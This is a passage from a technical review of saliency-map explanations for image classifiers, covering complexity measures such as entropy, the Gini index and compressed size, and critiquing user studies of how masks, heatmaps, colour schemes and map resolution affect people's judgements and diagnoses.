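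The other common measure is sparseness. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, calculated it with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest, $x_{(1)}$, to largest, $x_{(n)}$, the formula in Xplique's *Sparseness* documentation is

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\, x_{(i)}}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{(i)}} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

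The Gini index is 0 when all scores are equal and close to 1 when only one pixel has a nonzero score. If $k$ of $n$ pixels have equal nonzero scores and the rest are zero, the index is $1 - k/n$. A higher Gini index therefore means a simpler map, whereas higher entropy means a more complex one. This matches the documentation of Quantus, a widely used toolkit for evaluating explanations, which applies the index to absolute scores and lists higher values as better.

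This direction is easy to get wrong. Kares and colleagues used Quantus to compute both measures for three attribution methods, but they treated low sparseness as the sign of a concise map. They therefore concluded that the two measures disagreed, with Grad-CAM the most concise by sparseness and Guided Backpropagation the most concise by entropy. With the direction corrected, the measures rank the methods identically:

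| Method | Entropy (lower is simpler) | Gini index (higher is simpler) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 9.30 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 10.11 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 10.49 | 0.43 |

The correction also changes how to read the correlations they found between sparseness and people's performance.

Grad-CAM's maps rate as the most complex even though the method computes far fewer scores than Guided Backpropagation. Both measures count pixels in the enlarged map, and Grad-CAM's soft blob spreads scores over many of them. Its entropy of 10.49 corresponds to about 36,000 equally marked pixels, compared with about 11,000 for Guided Backpropagation. The latter's pencil-like drawing counts as simple because its thin lines leave most of the image unmarked.

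Entropy also depends on the map's resolution. Suppose a program enlarges a 14-by-14 grid to 224 by 224 by copying each score into a block of 256 pixels. The entropy rises by $\ln 256$, or about 5.5, although the map contains no new information. The Gini index stays the same. Researchers can therefore compare entropies only between maps of the same size.

### Simple maps that leave out the wrong things

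Neither measure uses the model, so neither can show whether a map is simple for a good reason. Chalasani and colleagues trained classifiers on images altered slightly to provoke errors, a technique called adversarial training. On small pictures of digits and clothing, this change to the classifiers made Integrated Gradients maps much sparser, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

A map can also be sparse because it omits important features. *GANMEX* (2020) evaluates maps meant to explain why a model chose one class rather than a specific alternative. These maps should be sparse, because they should mark only the features that distinguish the two classes. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline achieved a Gini index comparable to those of the best methods, but the paper suggests that it did so partly by hiding key features. The same weakness can make a black beetle vanish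 from a map with a black baseline.

A measure by Nguyen and Martínez, which *What Makes a Good Explanation?* calls effective complexity, does use the model. It is the smallest number of important features that must remain for the model's expected loss to stay within a chosen tolerance, and a lower number means a simpler explanation. The invented wolf classifier needs both the animal and the snow to label an image "wolf", so its effective complexity is two regions if the tolerance rules out a change of label. The measure describes how much the model needs, so a viewer could still find those two regions hard to make out if the map is poorly drawn.

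### How much detail the picture contains

Measures of the finished picture account for where the marks are. In theory, researchers could measure a picture's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this length for every picture, so they use the size of a compressed file instead. Compression exploits regularities, so a smaller file indicates a simpler picture.

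The measured complexity depends on the type of compression. Ordinary JPEG describes an image as a sum of smooth waves, and it needs many fine waves to reproduce a hard edge. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes files for line drawings larger than their complexity warrants, so they used two modes of a newer format, JPEG XL. The lossless mode predicts each pixel from its neighbours and stores only the errors, so the file size reflects how often the picture departs from a predictable pattern. They included the lossy mode, which uses waves, because human vision is also sensitive to how coarse or fine a pattern is.

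They also measured **local entropy**. This divides the picture into $B$ blocks, computes the entropy of the grey levels in each block, and averages the results:

$$H_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big(-\sum_{v} q_b(v)\log_2 q_b(v)\Big)$$

Here $q_b(v)$ is the fraction of pixels in block $b$ that have grey level $v$. Their pictures were 256 by 256 pixels, and their blocks were 11 by 11. Lower local entropy means a simpler picture.

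Local entropy measures something quite different from the entropy of the scores. A map with the same score everywhere has the highest possible score entropy, because no pixel stands out. Displayed as an image, it is a plain grey rectangle with a local entropy of zero and a tiny compressed file. The same map therefore counts as complex by score entropy but simple by local entropy and file size.

### The same scores in a different arrangement

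A map of 4 by 4 pixels shows what the score measures miss. In each of these three maps, four pixels have a score of 1 and the other twelve have a score of 0:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

Each marked pixel holds a quarter of the total, so the entropy of every map is

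$$H = -4 \times \tfrac14 \ln \tfrac14 = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

For the Gini index, the four marked pixels take positions 13 to 16 in the sorted list:

$$G = \frac{2(13+14+15+16)}{16 \times 4} - \frac{17}{16} = 0.75$$

Both measures give the same result for all three maps, although a viewer sees one square in the first two and four separate dots in the third. Outline length captures this difference, because a two-by-two square has an outline of 8 pixel sides, while four isolated pixels have 4 sides each, or 16 in total.

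| Measure | Simpler means | Square in corner | Square in centre | Four dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of scores | lower | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Gini index | higher | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Outline, in pixel sides | lower | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong guesses from left neighbour | lower | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Local entropy, 2-by-2 blocks | lower | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The fourth row counts the errors made by a toy version of predictive compression, which predicts that each pixel matches the one to its left and treats everything beyond the edge as 0. The dots cause twice as many errors as the squares, so they would take more space to store.

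Local entropy depends on where the square is. In the corner, the square fills one block exactly, so every block is uniform and the local entropy is zero. In the centre, it puts one pixel in each block, which gives the same local entropy as the four dots. Position should matter less in larger pictures with many blocks. But local entropy doesn't measure how pixels are arranged inside a block, which is why Zhang and colleagues combined it with file size.

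Entropy and the Gini index, the two measures researchers use most often to score map complexity, ignore where the scores fall in the image. Scattering a region's pixels over the whole photograph would turn a solid patch into speckle without changing either measure. They therefore don't capture much of what a viewer would call clutter, which matters most when comparing pixel-level maps with region-based ones.

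### Where the measures disagree

Zhang and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with several kinds of line drawing, all made from photographs of faces. The Grad-CAM maps had the smallest JPEG XL files, which would make them the simplest images, but they also had higher local entropy than the line drawings. Zhang and colleagues report this inconsistency and say that no reliable measure exists for comparing such different types of image.

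The calculations suggest that the measures conflict because local entropy gives higher complexity scores to gradual shading, while predictive compression gives them to sharp edges. For example, an 11-by-11 block from the edge of a soft blob, in which each column is one shade lighter than the last, contains eleven grey levels in equal amounts. Its entropy is therefore $\log_2 11$, or about 3.5 bits, but its shading is so regular that it compresses to a very small size. A white block of the same size crossed by a black line one pixel wide has an entropy of only about 0.4 bits because nearly all its pixels are white, but the line creates two abrupt changes in every row, which increase the compressed size.

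The way the map was displayed also made a large difference to measured complexity. When Zhang and colleagues used the saliency map as a mask over the photograph, so that the important parts of the face remained visible, the result was among the most complex pictures by both measures. Most of the detail in it came from the photograph. Researchers who report complexity therefore need to specify whether they measured the map alone or the picture that participants saw.

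Processing that makes a map easier to see can also make it more complex by these measures. The made-up row of five pixels from the discussion of displays had absolute scores of 4, 0.2, 1, 2.4 and 40. Its entropy is 0.61 and its Gini index is 0.69, because the last pixel accounts for most of the total. Clipping the scores at 4 raises the entropy to 1.34 and lowers the Gini index to 0.37, and both changes indicate a more complex map.

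The measures of detail match expectations better within one type of picture. When Zhang and colleagues drew their sketches with 4, 6, 12, 24 and 36 strokes, measured complexity rose with the number of strokes. It is probably safer to compare versions of one kind of map than to compare a heatmap with an outline.

### Which measures match human ratings

Chu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Visualization Image Complex?*, asked people to judge complexity directly. They showed 349 participants pairs taken from 1,800 charts, diagrams and other visualizations, and asked which image in each pair was more complex, meaning that it had more "detail or intricacy". From 27,571 comparisons they calculated a complexity score for every image, much as a chess rating summarises wins and losses. They then tested how well twelve computed measures predicted these scores when combined in one statistical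 model. Six of the results are most relevant to saliency maps:

| Measure | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge density (share of pixels on an edge) | 0.36 | < 0.001 |
| Number of distinct colours | 0.28 | < 0.001 |
| Density of corner points | 0.24 | < 0.001 |
| Feature congestion | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Compressed size | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Entropy of grey levels | −0.02 | 0.87 |

People rated images as more complex when they had more edges, corners and colours. Compressed size and the entropy of grey levels added almost nothing to the prediction of these ratings. Edge density, the best predictor, is closely related to outline length, which separated the square from the dots in the 4-by-4 example.

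Compressed size may still be related to perceived complexity, despite its weak result. Chu and colleagues caution that a small coefficient may mean that a measure overlaps with others in the model, and several of the entropy-based measures were highly correlated. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Machado and colleagues to support file size as a plausible estimate of perceived complexity. All twelve measures together explained only 41 percent of the variation in people's complexity ratings.

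Of the 1,800 images, 185 were continuous heatmaps or similar images, in which colour varies smoothly across given positions. For these, the only significant predictor was feature congestion (p = 0.003), which uses local variation in colour, contrast and orientation to estimate how hard it would be to add a new item that reliably drew attention. For 126 grids with discrete cells, the significant predictors were again edges, corners and colours. Although none of the images was chosen as a saliency map, these results suggest that researchers may need different measures for a smooth Grad-CAM heatmap and a speckled pixel-level map.

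Across the full collection, people rated greyscale images and those with few colours as less complex than more colourful ones. Drawing a saliency map in shades of one colour instead of a rainbow might therefore make it look simpler even though the scores stay the same, which is another reason to measure the finished picture. This is still a guess, because the number of colours did not significantly predict complexity ratings for the continuous heatmaps.

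Chu and colleagues did not test the Gini index or the entropy of attribution scores, so their study does not show how well these standard measures of map complexity match perception. They deliberately left out ratings of readability and understandability, and gave participants no task that required using the images. Perceived complexity and comprehension may be related, but their ratings of perceived complexity cannot establish that.

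### The claim that sparser maps are easier to understand

Papers on saliency maps often treat sparseness as a benefit to the viewer. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, a survey of explanation methods for models that locate objects in images, say that high sparsity makes a map clearer and easier to comprehend. They add that it can significantly influence users' understanding and trust. Their measure is neither entropy nor the Gini index but the highest score divided by the average score:

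$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{\max_i x_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i}$$

A higher value means a sparser map. All three 4-by-4 maps have a sparsity of 4, so this measure is also unaffected by how the pixels are arranged. It depends heavily on the brightest pixel, so clipping the five-pixel row reduces the row's sparsity from 4.2 to 1.7.

The survey cites only one paper for its claim, a 2024 paper by Liu, Zhang, Chan and Hsiao on explanations guided by human attention. That paper compares saliency maps with records of human attention to test whether the maps mark the places people look at. The survey reports no result showing that sparser maps helped people understand a model better, and no experiment of its own on the question.

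Other sources offer similarly indirect support. Chalasani and colleagues call sparse explanations "human-friendly" and cite a 2019 work by Molnar. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* asserts that a few highly important regions are a better sign of a good explanation than several mildly relevant ones. It also treats sparsity as separate from smoothness and spatial locality, a distinction lost when researchers use the Gini index as their only measure of simplicity.

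These claims rest mainly on the argument that human capacity is limited, which is plausible but doesn't show that any of these formulas measures the relevant kind of simplicity. A result from Kares and colleagues also counts against a general rule that sparser maps are better. Their participants estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM, the least sparse of the three maps, although the maps also differed in many other ways.

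## Experiments that change how one model's maps are displayed

Unlike Kares and colleagues, who compared three attribution methods, some researchers have kept one model's scores and changed only how they drew them.

### Masks, contour lines and heatmaps

Zhao and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind. They computed Grad-CAM scores for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and drew them as masks, contour lines or heatmaps. They recruited 90 participants, 41 of them college students and 49 from the recruitment site Prolific. Each participant saw only one type of display, with 30 people assigned to each.

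In each of 60 trials, a participant saw a photograph with one object outlined, along with nine versions of a saliency map in a three-by-three grid. All nine versions used the same scores and the same type of display, but their settings differed. The settings were the threshold for masks, the score of the lowest line for contours, and the two cut-offs between which the colours change for heatmaps. The participant picked every version they thought faithfully captured the object, and could pick none. The instructions asked whether the marked regions covered most of the object, stayed mostly inside it and included its most characteristic parts. Zhao and colleagues chose a grid because when they tried showing one version at a time, answers varied widely and depended on the order of the versions.

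They deliberately used doubtful cases, since a map that plainly fits or misses an object should look that way in any display. To find them, they cut each map at the midpoint between its lowest and highest score and compared the marked area $S$ with the object $G$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{share on object} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S \cup G|}$$

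In twenty of each participant's trials, the maps covered too much. Their coverage was at least 0.75, but no more than 0.25 of the marked area was on the object. In another twenty, the maps covered too little. Their coverage was no more than 0.25, but at least 0.75 of the marked area was on the object. In the remaining twenty, both values were between 0.35 and 0.65.

If an object takes up 100 pixels and the map marks 400, of which 80 are on the object, the coverage is 0.8, the share of the map on the object is 0.2, and the overlap is 80/420, or 0.19. If the object takes up 400 pixels and the map marks 100, again with 80 in common, the overlap is still 0.19. The overlap is the same for both errors, but the participants accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map covered too much and 2.41 when it covered too little. They evidently tolerated maps that extended beyond the object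 as long as the object was included.

Display had no significant effect by itself. Zhao and colleagues had expected this for badly fitting maps, because no drawing can make a map fit an object it misses. The displays diverged as the overlap improved:

| | Contours | Heatmaps | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope: extra versions accepted per unit of overlap | 8.53 | 7.96 | 4.36 |
| The same for a rise in overlap from 0.05 to 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
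| Versions accepted when the map covered too much | 4.24 | 3.90 | 2.63 |

The difference in slopes was significant (p = 0.0009), although contours and heatmaps did not differ significantly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people used the extra information in these two displays. In one trial with a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another participant accepted three of the nine masks made from the same scores. The heatmap viewer seemed to discount the dim areas around the bear and to overlook a dark band across its waist, which cut the bear in two in the masks.

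This result is evidence against the simplest display, but the counting method may have exaggerated the difference. A mask changes shape whenever its threshold changes, so only a few of the nine masks are likely to fit the object. A heatmap or a set of contours shows where the scores peak at most settings. Masks may therefore have done worse partly because many in the grid had poorly chosen thresholds, and a mask with a well-chosen threshold could do better than masks did on average.

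Participants also rated their mental effort higher with contours (5.6) than with heatmaps (5.0) on NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Each rating has a margin of error of about 0.5, so the difference is tentative.

### Complicated maps

Participants also accepted fewer versions of maps with high entropy, especially among maps that covered too much. Entropy reflects how varied the score levels are, so a map with almost only very high and very low scores has low entropy. One participant accepted six of nine heatmaps for a simple map of a bird, while two were accepted for a complicated map of a rose hip.

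The size of the effect is uncertain. In the analysis of how many versions people accepted, the coefficient for entropy was −0.48 ± 0.80, a range that includes zero, though the effect varied significantly with the type of misfit. In a second analysis, which predicted each choice separately, the effect was clear for both masks (−2.05) and contours (−1.85), with p < 0.0001.

Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation for this finding that has little to do with comprehension, which weakens its apparent support for simple maps. A map with only two main levels looks much the same at every setting, so anyone who accepts one version will probably accept most of them. A map with many levels changes from one setting to the next, and fewer of its versions can fit the object. The finding also doesn't support choosing a display to suit each map, because entropy had about the same effect in all three displays.

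People accepted more versions when the object had a complicated outline, although Zhao and colleagues had predicted that simple, rounded shapes would be easier to judge. The object's shape did not affect how the displays compared.

### The choice of threshold

Across the nine settings, for both masks and contours, participants favoured low thresholds when the map covered too little and high thresholds when it covered too much, choosing the version whose marked area most closely matched the object. They accepted higher thresholds for contours than for masks.

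For heatmaps, the lower cut-off influenced acceptance most. The width of the colour range mattered much less. People responded similarly to the full range of scores and to a narrower, higher-contrast range centred on the same value. Designers may therefore have some freedom to raise a heatmap's contrast if they keep the same midpoint.

No single threshold suits every map, and Zhao and colleagues built a prototype tool to help designers choose a threshold. As a designer adjusts it with a slider, the tool predicts how people will judge the resulting map. The tool predicted that people would reject one map, which marked a hand as well as the microphone it was holding, at every setting, but would accept another across a wide range of settings.

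Someone could easily misuse such a tool by choosing the threshold with the highest predicted acceptance for each image, which would make the model appear to focus on objects more precisely than it does. Zhao and colleagues state that their predictions do not identify a best setting.

### Why acceptance is not understanding

A participant who accepts a map has judged that the marked area fits the object, and this judgement has no correct answer that could be scored as accuracy. By the instructions' standard, maps that covered too much should often have been rejected, since at most a quarter of the area they marked at the midpoint was on the object. Heatmap viewers accepted more of these maps than mask viewers did. The number of acceptances cannot show whether they read the colours well and saw that the brightest part was in the right place, or were simply too lenient.

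Acceptance is an even weaker measure of whether participants understood the model, because they did not have to predict or explain anything it did. Zhao and colleagues computed maps for ResNet-50's five highest-ranked labels, and for the correct label if the network had missed it. Some maps therefore explained a label that did not belong to the outlined object. Such a map may mark the grass beside a dog and still be faithful to the network. A participant who rejects it is right that it does not mark the dog, but has not learned anything about the network.

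The opposite error is also possible. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model labels a picture of a beagle "grass", but its map covers the dog well enough that a viewer expects the label "beagle". They treat judging alignment as one step in using saliency maps, which people take before making any decision about the model. Their results show that the display affects this step, but testing whether it also affects the decision requires a different task.

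In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants rated a plain bounding box around the suspicious area as more understandable than a heatmap, with average scores of 3.67 and 2.73. Showing no explanation scored 3.24, which was also higher than the heatmap. Participants rated the box above the heatmap for practical use as well, at 3.55 against 2.42. Few thought that the box gave enough information, and only 3 percent strongly agreed that it was sufficiently complete. The ratings reflect participants' opinions, including whether an explanation would speed up a diagnosis, and don't establish that anyone diagnosed faster or better with a box.

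### Fine and coarse maps of spinal fractures

Unlike acceptance, a diagnosis can be scored as right or wrong. In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) tested maps with eight spine surgeons and eight musculoskeletal radiologists. They trained a ResNeXt-50 classifier to detect fractures in the middle and lower spine, using 630 cropped X-rays from 151 patients. CT and MRI scans provided the correct answers. Two specialists picked 18 test images of varied difficulty for the experiment.

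The researchers kept the model and attribution method the same and varied the level of detail by applying Grad-CAM to different layers of the network. The coarse maps came from the last convolutional layer, which is the usual choice, and the fine maps came from the layer block before it. In a standard ResNeXt-50, the earlier block's grid has twice as many positions in each direction, and so four times as many scores. The two layers also respond to different patterns, so the maps differ in their scores as well as their display.

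They also varied the colours. One group of physicians saw a conventional scale from red to blue, whatever the classifier's answer. The other group saw class-dependent colours, with shades of red if the classifier had found a fracture and shades of blue if it had not. A physician had suggested this scheme in earlier research because viewers can't tell the classifier's answer at a glance from the conventional colours.

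Each physician saw nine images with fine maps and nine with coarse maps, and could drag a slider to compare the X-ray with the map. The physicians gave a diagnosis for each image and rated their confidence, the difficulty of the case and the usefulness of the map. Famiglini and colleagues report differences in accuracy rather than the accuracies themselves. In percentage points, with p-values adjusted for the number of tests, the main results are:

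| | Fine minus coarse | p | Conventional minus class-dependent colours | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All physicians and images | +4.1 | 0.044 | +4.9 | 0.001 |
| Up to 5 years' experience | +1.3 | 0.672 | +9.7 | 0.004 |
| More than 5 years' experience | +6.9 | 0.037 | +4.1 | 0.176 |
| Classifier reported a fracture | +13.4 | 0.001 | +5.5 | 0.027 |
| Classifier reported no fracture | −5.9 | 0.073 | +8.4 | 0.009 |
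| Easier cases | +7.0 | 0.004 | +4.0 | 0.073 |
| Harder cases | −1.9 | 0.672 | +10.3 | 0.010 |

Physicians were more accurate overall with finer maps. The advantage was largest when the classifier reported a fracture, and it disappeared in harder cases. When the classifier reported no fracture, physicians did somewhat worse with the finer maps, but not significantly. A map has to highlight something even when the spine is healthy, and perhaps a small, precise mark on healthy bone looks too much like a finding.

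The abstract states that conventional colours yielded higher accuracy "across all groups", and they did come out ahead in every row of the table. Müller's review reports that each effect appeared in only one experience group. If only significant results count, this is also correct, since colour mattered for the less experienced physicians and level of detail for the more experienced ones. But a significant result in one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ. Famiglini and colleagues did not test that difference directly, so the idea that experts need detail and novices need familiar colours is only a hypothesis.

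### How much weight the fracture results can bear

The differences are small in absolute terms. Sixteen physicians each judged nine images with fine maps and nine with coarse maps, which makes 144 diagnoses for each type of map. An advantage of 4.1 points is about six diagnoses.

Those diagnoses were also of different X-rays, because all the physicians saw the same map for a given image, either fine or coarse. One difficult image among the nine with coarse maps would be enough to produce the whole effect if six extra physicians misdiagnosed it. Famiglini and colleagues compared how difficult the physicians found the two sets of images, saw no significant difference (p = 0.175), and concluded that the maps must be responsible. With so few images, this is weak evidence that the two sets were equally difficult. Showing half of the physicians the fine map of each image and the other half the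 coarse one would have solved the problem.

The p-values are also probably too low. They come from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. Famiglini and colleagues first enlarged the data by random oversampling, and they appear to have drawn samples of 100 from only 16 physicians. Copies of the same physicians add no information, but they shrink the apparent margin of error. For the overall effect of colour, the reported interval is 4.4 to 5.4 points. With eight physicians in each colour group, one changed diagnosis moves a group's accuracy by 0.7 points, so two changed diagnoses would move it by more than the width of the interval.

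A rough check is possible because they calculated their effect sizes, Cohen's $d$, from the original data. For two groups of $n$ accuracy values each, an ordinary t-test gives

$$t = d\sqrt{n/2}$$

For level of detail, $d$ is 0.383 and $n$ is 16, so $t$ is 1.08 and $p$ is about 0.29. A test that compared each physician's results between fine and coarse maps might be more sensitive. For colour, $d$ is 1.009 with groups of eight, so $t$ is 2.02 and $p$ is about 0.06. The evidence is stronger for cases in which the classifier reported a fracture, where $d$ is 1.113 and $p$ is about 0.004, but that result depends on only a handful of images with each kind of map.

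The reported overall advantage of conventional colours, 4.9 points, also looks wrong. The advantage was 8.3 points with fine maps and 5.6 with coarse ones. Since every physician saw nine of each, the overall advantage should be midway between them, at about 7 points. This doesn't change the direction of the effect, but its exact size is doubtful.

The physicians were more confident with fine maps, clearly so in the group with class-dependent colours, but their ratings of usefulness did not differ reliably between fine and coarse maps. They found maps more useful when the classifier was right. The experiment had no condition without maps, so it can't show whether either kind was better than the classifier's answer alone. However, *Color Shadows 2* (Natali, Famiglini and colleagues, 2023) reports that radiologists performed clearly better on the same diagnostic task when they used activation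 maps.

### Detail and clutter

If finer maps do have an advantage, it need not contradict the case for simplicity. Famiglini and colleagues attribute it to the finer maps being more "focused" on the anatomical landmarks that matter for a diagnosis, while the coarse ones were broader and less specific.

They give two examples, both chosen by one author. The first is a Chance fracture, a rare type in which the break runs from front to back through the vertebra. The fine map marked a telltale kink at the front of the bone, while the coarse map mainly highlighted the bony projection at the back, which this type of fracture does not involve. Neither map marked the break where it passed through the pedicles, which connect the front of the vertebra to the back. In the second, a more common fracture had barely changed the shape of the vertebra. The fine map marked the right spot, and the coarse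 map highlighted a slightly larger area that was too high, over the disc between two vertebrae.

Detail here means the size of the smallest thing a map can pick out, and clutter means the number of marks that draw the viewer's attention. A map with one small mark on a kink in the bone is detailed but uncluttered, and a coarse map with several large blobs can be cluttered without being detailed. An experienced physician may gain from a precise mark because it points to a meaningful landmark. Famiglini and colleagues suggest that a less experienced physician may not recognise the landmark, in which case a broad patch would be equally useful.

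However, their paper is inconsistent about which maps were more focused. The methods section describes the fine maps as showing pixel-level structures and the coarse ones as highlighting "more focused areas". A later study of the same 630 X-rays, *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* (Pe, Famiglini and colleagues, 2024), suggests that finer maps can be more cluttered. Its maps from the earlier layer highlighted many small regions across the image, while those from the last layer highlighted fewer, broader ones. The study used HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that keeps the gradient at each position instead of averaging it, so its maps may not look exactly like the ones the 16 physicians saw.

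The highlighted area in the coarse maps also varied with the classifier's confidence, which could help a viewer. Pe and colleagues saw no clear relationship between area and confidence in the fine maps.

### Whether the maps match what clinicians mark

Pe and colleagues also asked four radiologists, two of them residents, to mark the fracture in 27 X-rays, and combined their marks into one reference area. The coarse maps covered 27 percent of that area on average, and the fine maps 5 percent. Overlap, which also penalises highlighting outside the reference area, was 7.3 percent for the coarse maps and 3.8 percent for the fine ones. The coarse maps also scored higher with two other ways of producing the maps.

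Cabitza (2026), in *Spot the Relevance*, reached a similar result with 12 spinal X-rays, six specialists and four versions of Grad-CAM. Maps from the last layer scored significantly higher on relevance, one of two measures of agreement with the areas the specialists had marked, but the difference was smaller on the other measure, pertinence. All the maps fell short of the specialists' own annotations.

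So the coarse maps agreed better with clinicians' marks, but diagnoses were better with the fine maps, possibly because agreement with the marks is a poor guide to a map's usefulness. A small mark on the kink in a Chance fracture covers little of the fracture but could be enough to reveal it. Broad maps also have an advantage in coverage because they mark more of the image.

The reference area is unreliable. The four radiologists in Pe and colleagues' study had an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.025, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When experts disagree this much about where a fracture is, a low overlap with their combined marks may not mean the map is poor. Pe and colleagues did not test whether their maps improved diagnosis, and they call for a study that does.

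A fair test of detail would keep the marked area constant, as *MorphoSHAP* (2026) does in a study of ordinary photographs. Its 43 participants saw a heatmap together with a masked image and named the object. The masked region was the same size for every method, so no method could do better by revealing more of the picture. Participants were also asked which heatmap was clearest and most accurate, but they were told to avoid regions so broad that they were uninformative, so their answers will partly reflect that instruction.

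### Two maps instead of one

Another way to add detail is to show a map for each possible diagnosis. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2025) gave 16 spine surgeons and radiologists 18 difficult X-rays of vertebrae. The participants first made a diagnosis unaided, then saw one map with the evidence for a fracture and another with the evidence against, but no recommendation from the classifier.

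Experienced participants became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045), and confidence on these cases also rose. Less experienced participants benefited less, perhaps because weighing two maps was too demanding. Similarly, in Famiglini and colleagues' results, only the experienced physicians gained significantly from finer maps. This pattern fits the idea that extra detail helps people who know how to use it. But Cabitza and colleagues' participants always diagnosed unaided first, so a second look at the X-ray may account for some of the improvement. The study also had no group that saw a single map, so it is unclear whether the second map helped or hindered.

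### Colour schemes

Changing the colours of a map isolates the effect of display better than changing the layer, because it doesn't alter the scores. In the fracture experiment, Famiglini and colleagues attribute the advantage of the conventional colours to familiarity, since physicians had seen red-and-blue maps before but not the class-dependent scheme.

But the experiment also changed how physicians learned the classifier's answer. Those with conventional colours read it as text, while those with class-dependent colours had to infer it from whether the map was red or blue. The second group may have done worse because they misread or overlooked the answer, and adding a line of text might have removed the difference. The two groups also consisted of different people, with only about eight in each, so a few strong diagnosticians in one group could have affected the result.

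*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested colour on a larger scale, with 455 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person judged 16 images with maps from one attribution method, either Grad-CAM, LIME or Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer). The maps came in three colour schemes. BWR and Coolwarm run from blue to red through a pale middle, while Cividis, designed for people with colour vision deficiency, runs from dark blue to yellow. Participants decided whether the classifier's prediction was correct and rated their confidence, effort and efficiency.

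Labarta and colleagues wanted to separate the stages of understanding an explanation: its legibility (which is close to visual clarity), how easily people can process it, and how well it supports reasoning about the model. Colour should affect legibility first, and any difficulty there should carry over to the later stages.

Participants could hardly tell the classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones in any colour scheme. They were right 51.4 percent of the time, close to guessing, yet their average confidence was 73 percent. If the scoring treated "correct" as the positive answer, they accepted 70 percent of the correct predictions and 67 percent of the wrong ones.

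Labarta and colleagues conclude that colour affected people's experience but not their performance. Within each colour scheme, the table they cite compares the 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, most often colour blindness, with the 377 who did not. It doesn't compare the schemes with one another. The two groups were about equally accurate, but participants with an impairment were less confident and reported more effort. The effect size for confidence was 0.30, which means that a randomly chosen participant without an impairment would be more confident than a randomly chosen participant with one about 65 percent of the time.

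The gap in confidence was larger with Cividis (0.46) than with BWR (0.30), and larger still with Coolwarm (0.52). Labarta and colleagues take this as a sign that an accessible colour scheme can widen the gap. However, the p-values do not fit the stated group sizes. With 377 and 78 people, a gap of 0.46 should give a p-value far below 0.0001, but the table has 0.0016. The comparisons for Cividis and Coolwarm probably involved only about a quarter as many people as the one for BWR, so their larger gaps are less certain than they look. Labarta and colleagues also did not directly test whether the gaps differed.

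The near-chance accuracy is the bigger obstacle, because if people can't tell from a map whether a prediction is correct, making the map easier to see is unlikely to change their answers. Colour might still matter in a task where the map contains the information people need.

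## Experiments in which people see only the explanation

Some experiments hide the photograph to make sure that people's answers depend on the explanation. Participants see only the parts that a saliency map marks, or a drawing made from those parts, and say what the picture shows. Müller, Thoß and colleagues explain in *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024) that people recognise ordinary scenes instantly, so a map laid over a visible photograph can help them very little.

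These experiments test whether people can recognise what a map shows, not whether the map is faithful to the model. Suppose a classifier identifies goldfinches by the bird feeder they perch on. A faithful map would mark the feeder, and viewers who saw only the feeder would fail to say "goldfinch". If an unfaithful map marked the bird instead, viewers would easily name it. A poor score can therefore result from the features the model uses rather than from a flaw in the map, and a good score shows only that the map marks something people recognise.

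### Pixels and regions in a guessing game

*Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) adapted an online game in which one player uncovers parts of an image until the other can name it. An attribution method replaced the first player. About 3,200 online workers first saw the 5 percent of pixels that the method had scored highest, and saw more whenever they answered wrongly or chose "I don't know". The photographs showed 30 kinds of food and 95 kinds of animal, and all the maps explained a ResNet-50.

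Each method's score was the area under a curve that plots the share of correct answers, $a_i$, against the share of pixels on view, $r_i$:

$$\text{area} = \sum_i \tfrac12\,(r_i - r_{i-1})(a_i + a_{i-1})$$

This is the average accuracy over all levels of exposure, so higher is better:

| Order in which pixels appeared | Food | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 |
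| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 |
| Plain gradients | 0.396 | 0.608 |
| Random | 0.334 | 0.354 |

People recognised the object sooner with Grad-CAM's regions than with any pixel-level map, much sooner for food and slightly sooner for animals. SmoothGrad did slightly better than plain gradients on food and slightly worse on animals, so the averaging that makes its maps look cleaner did little to help recognition.

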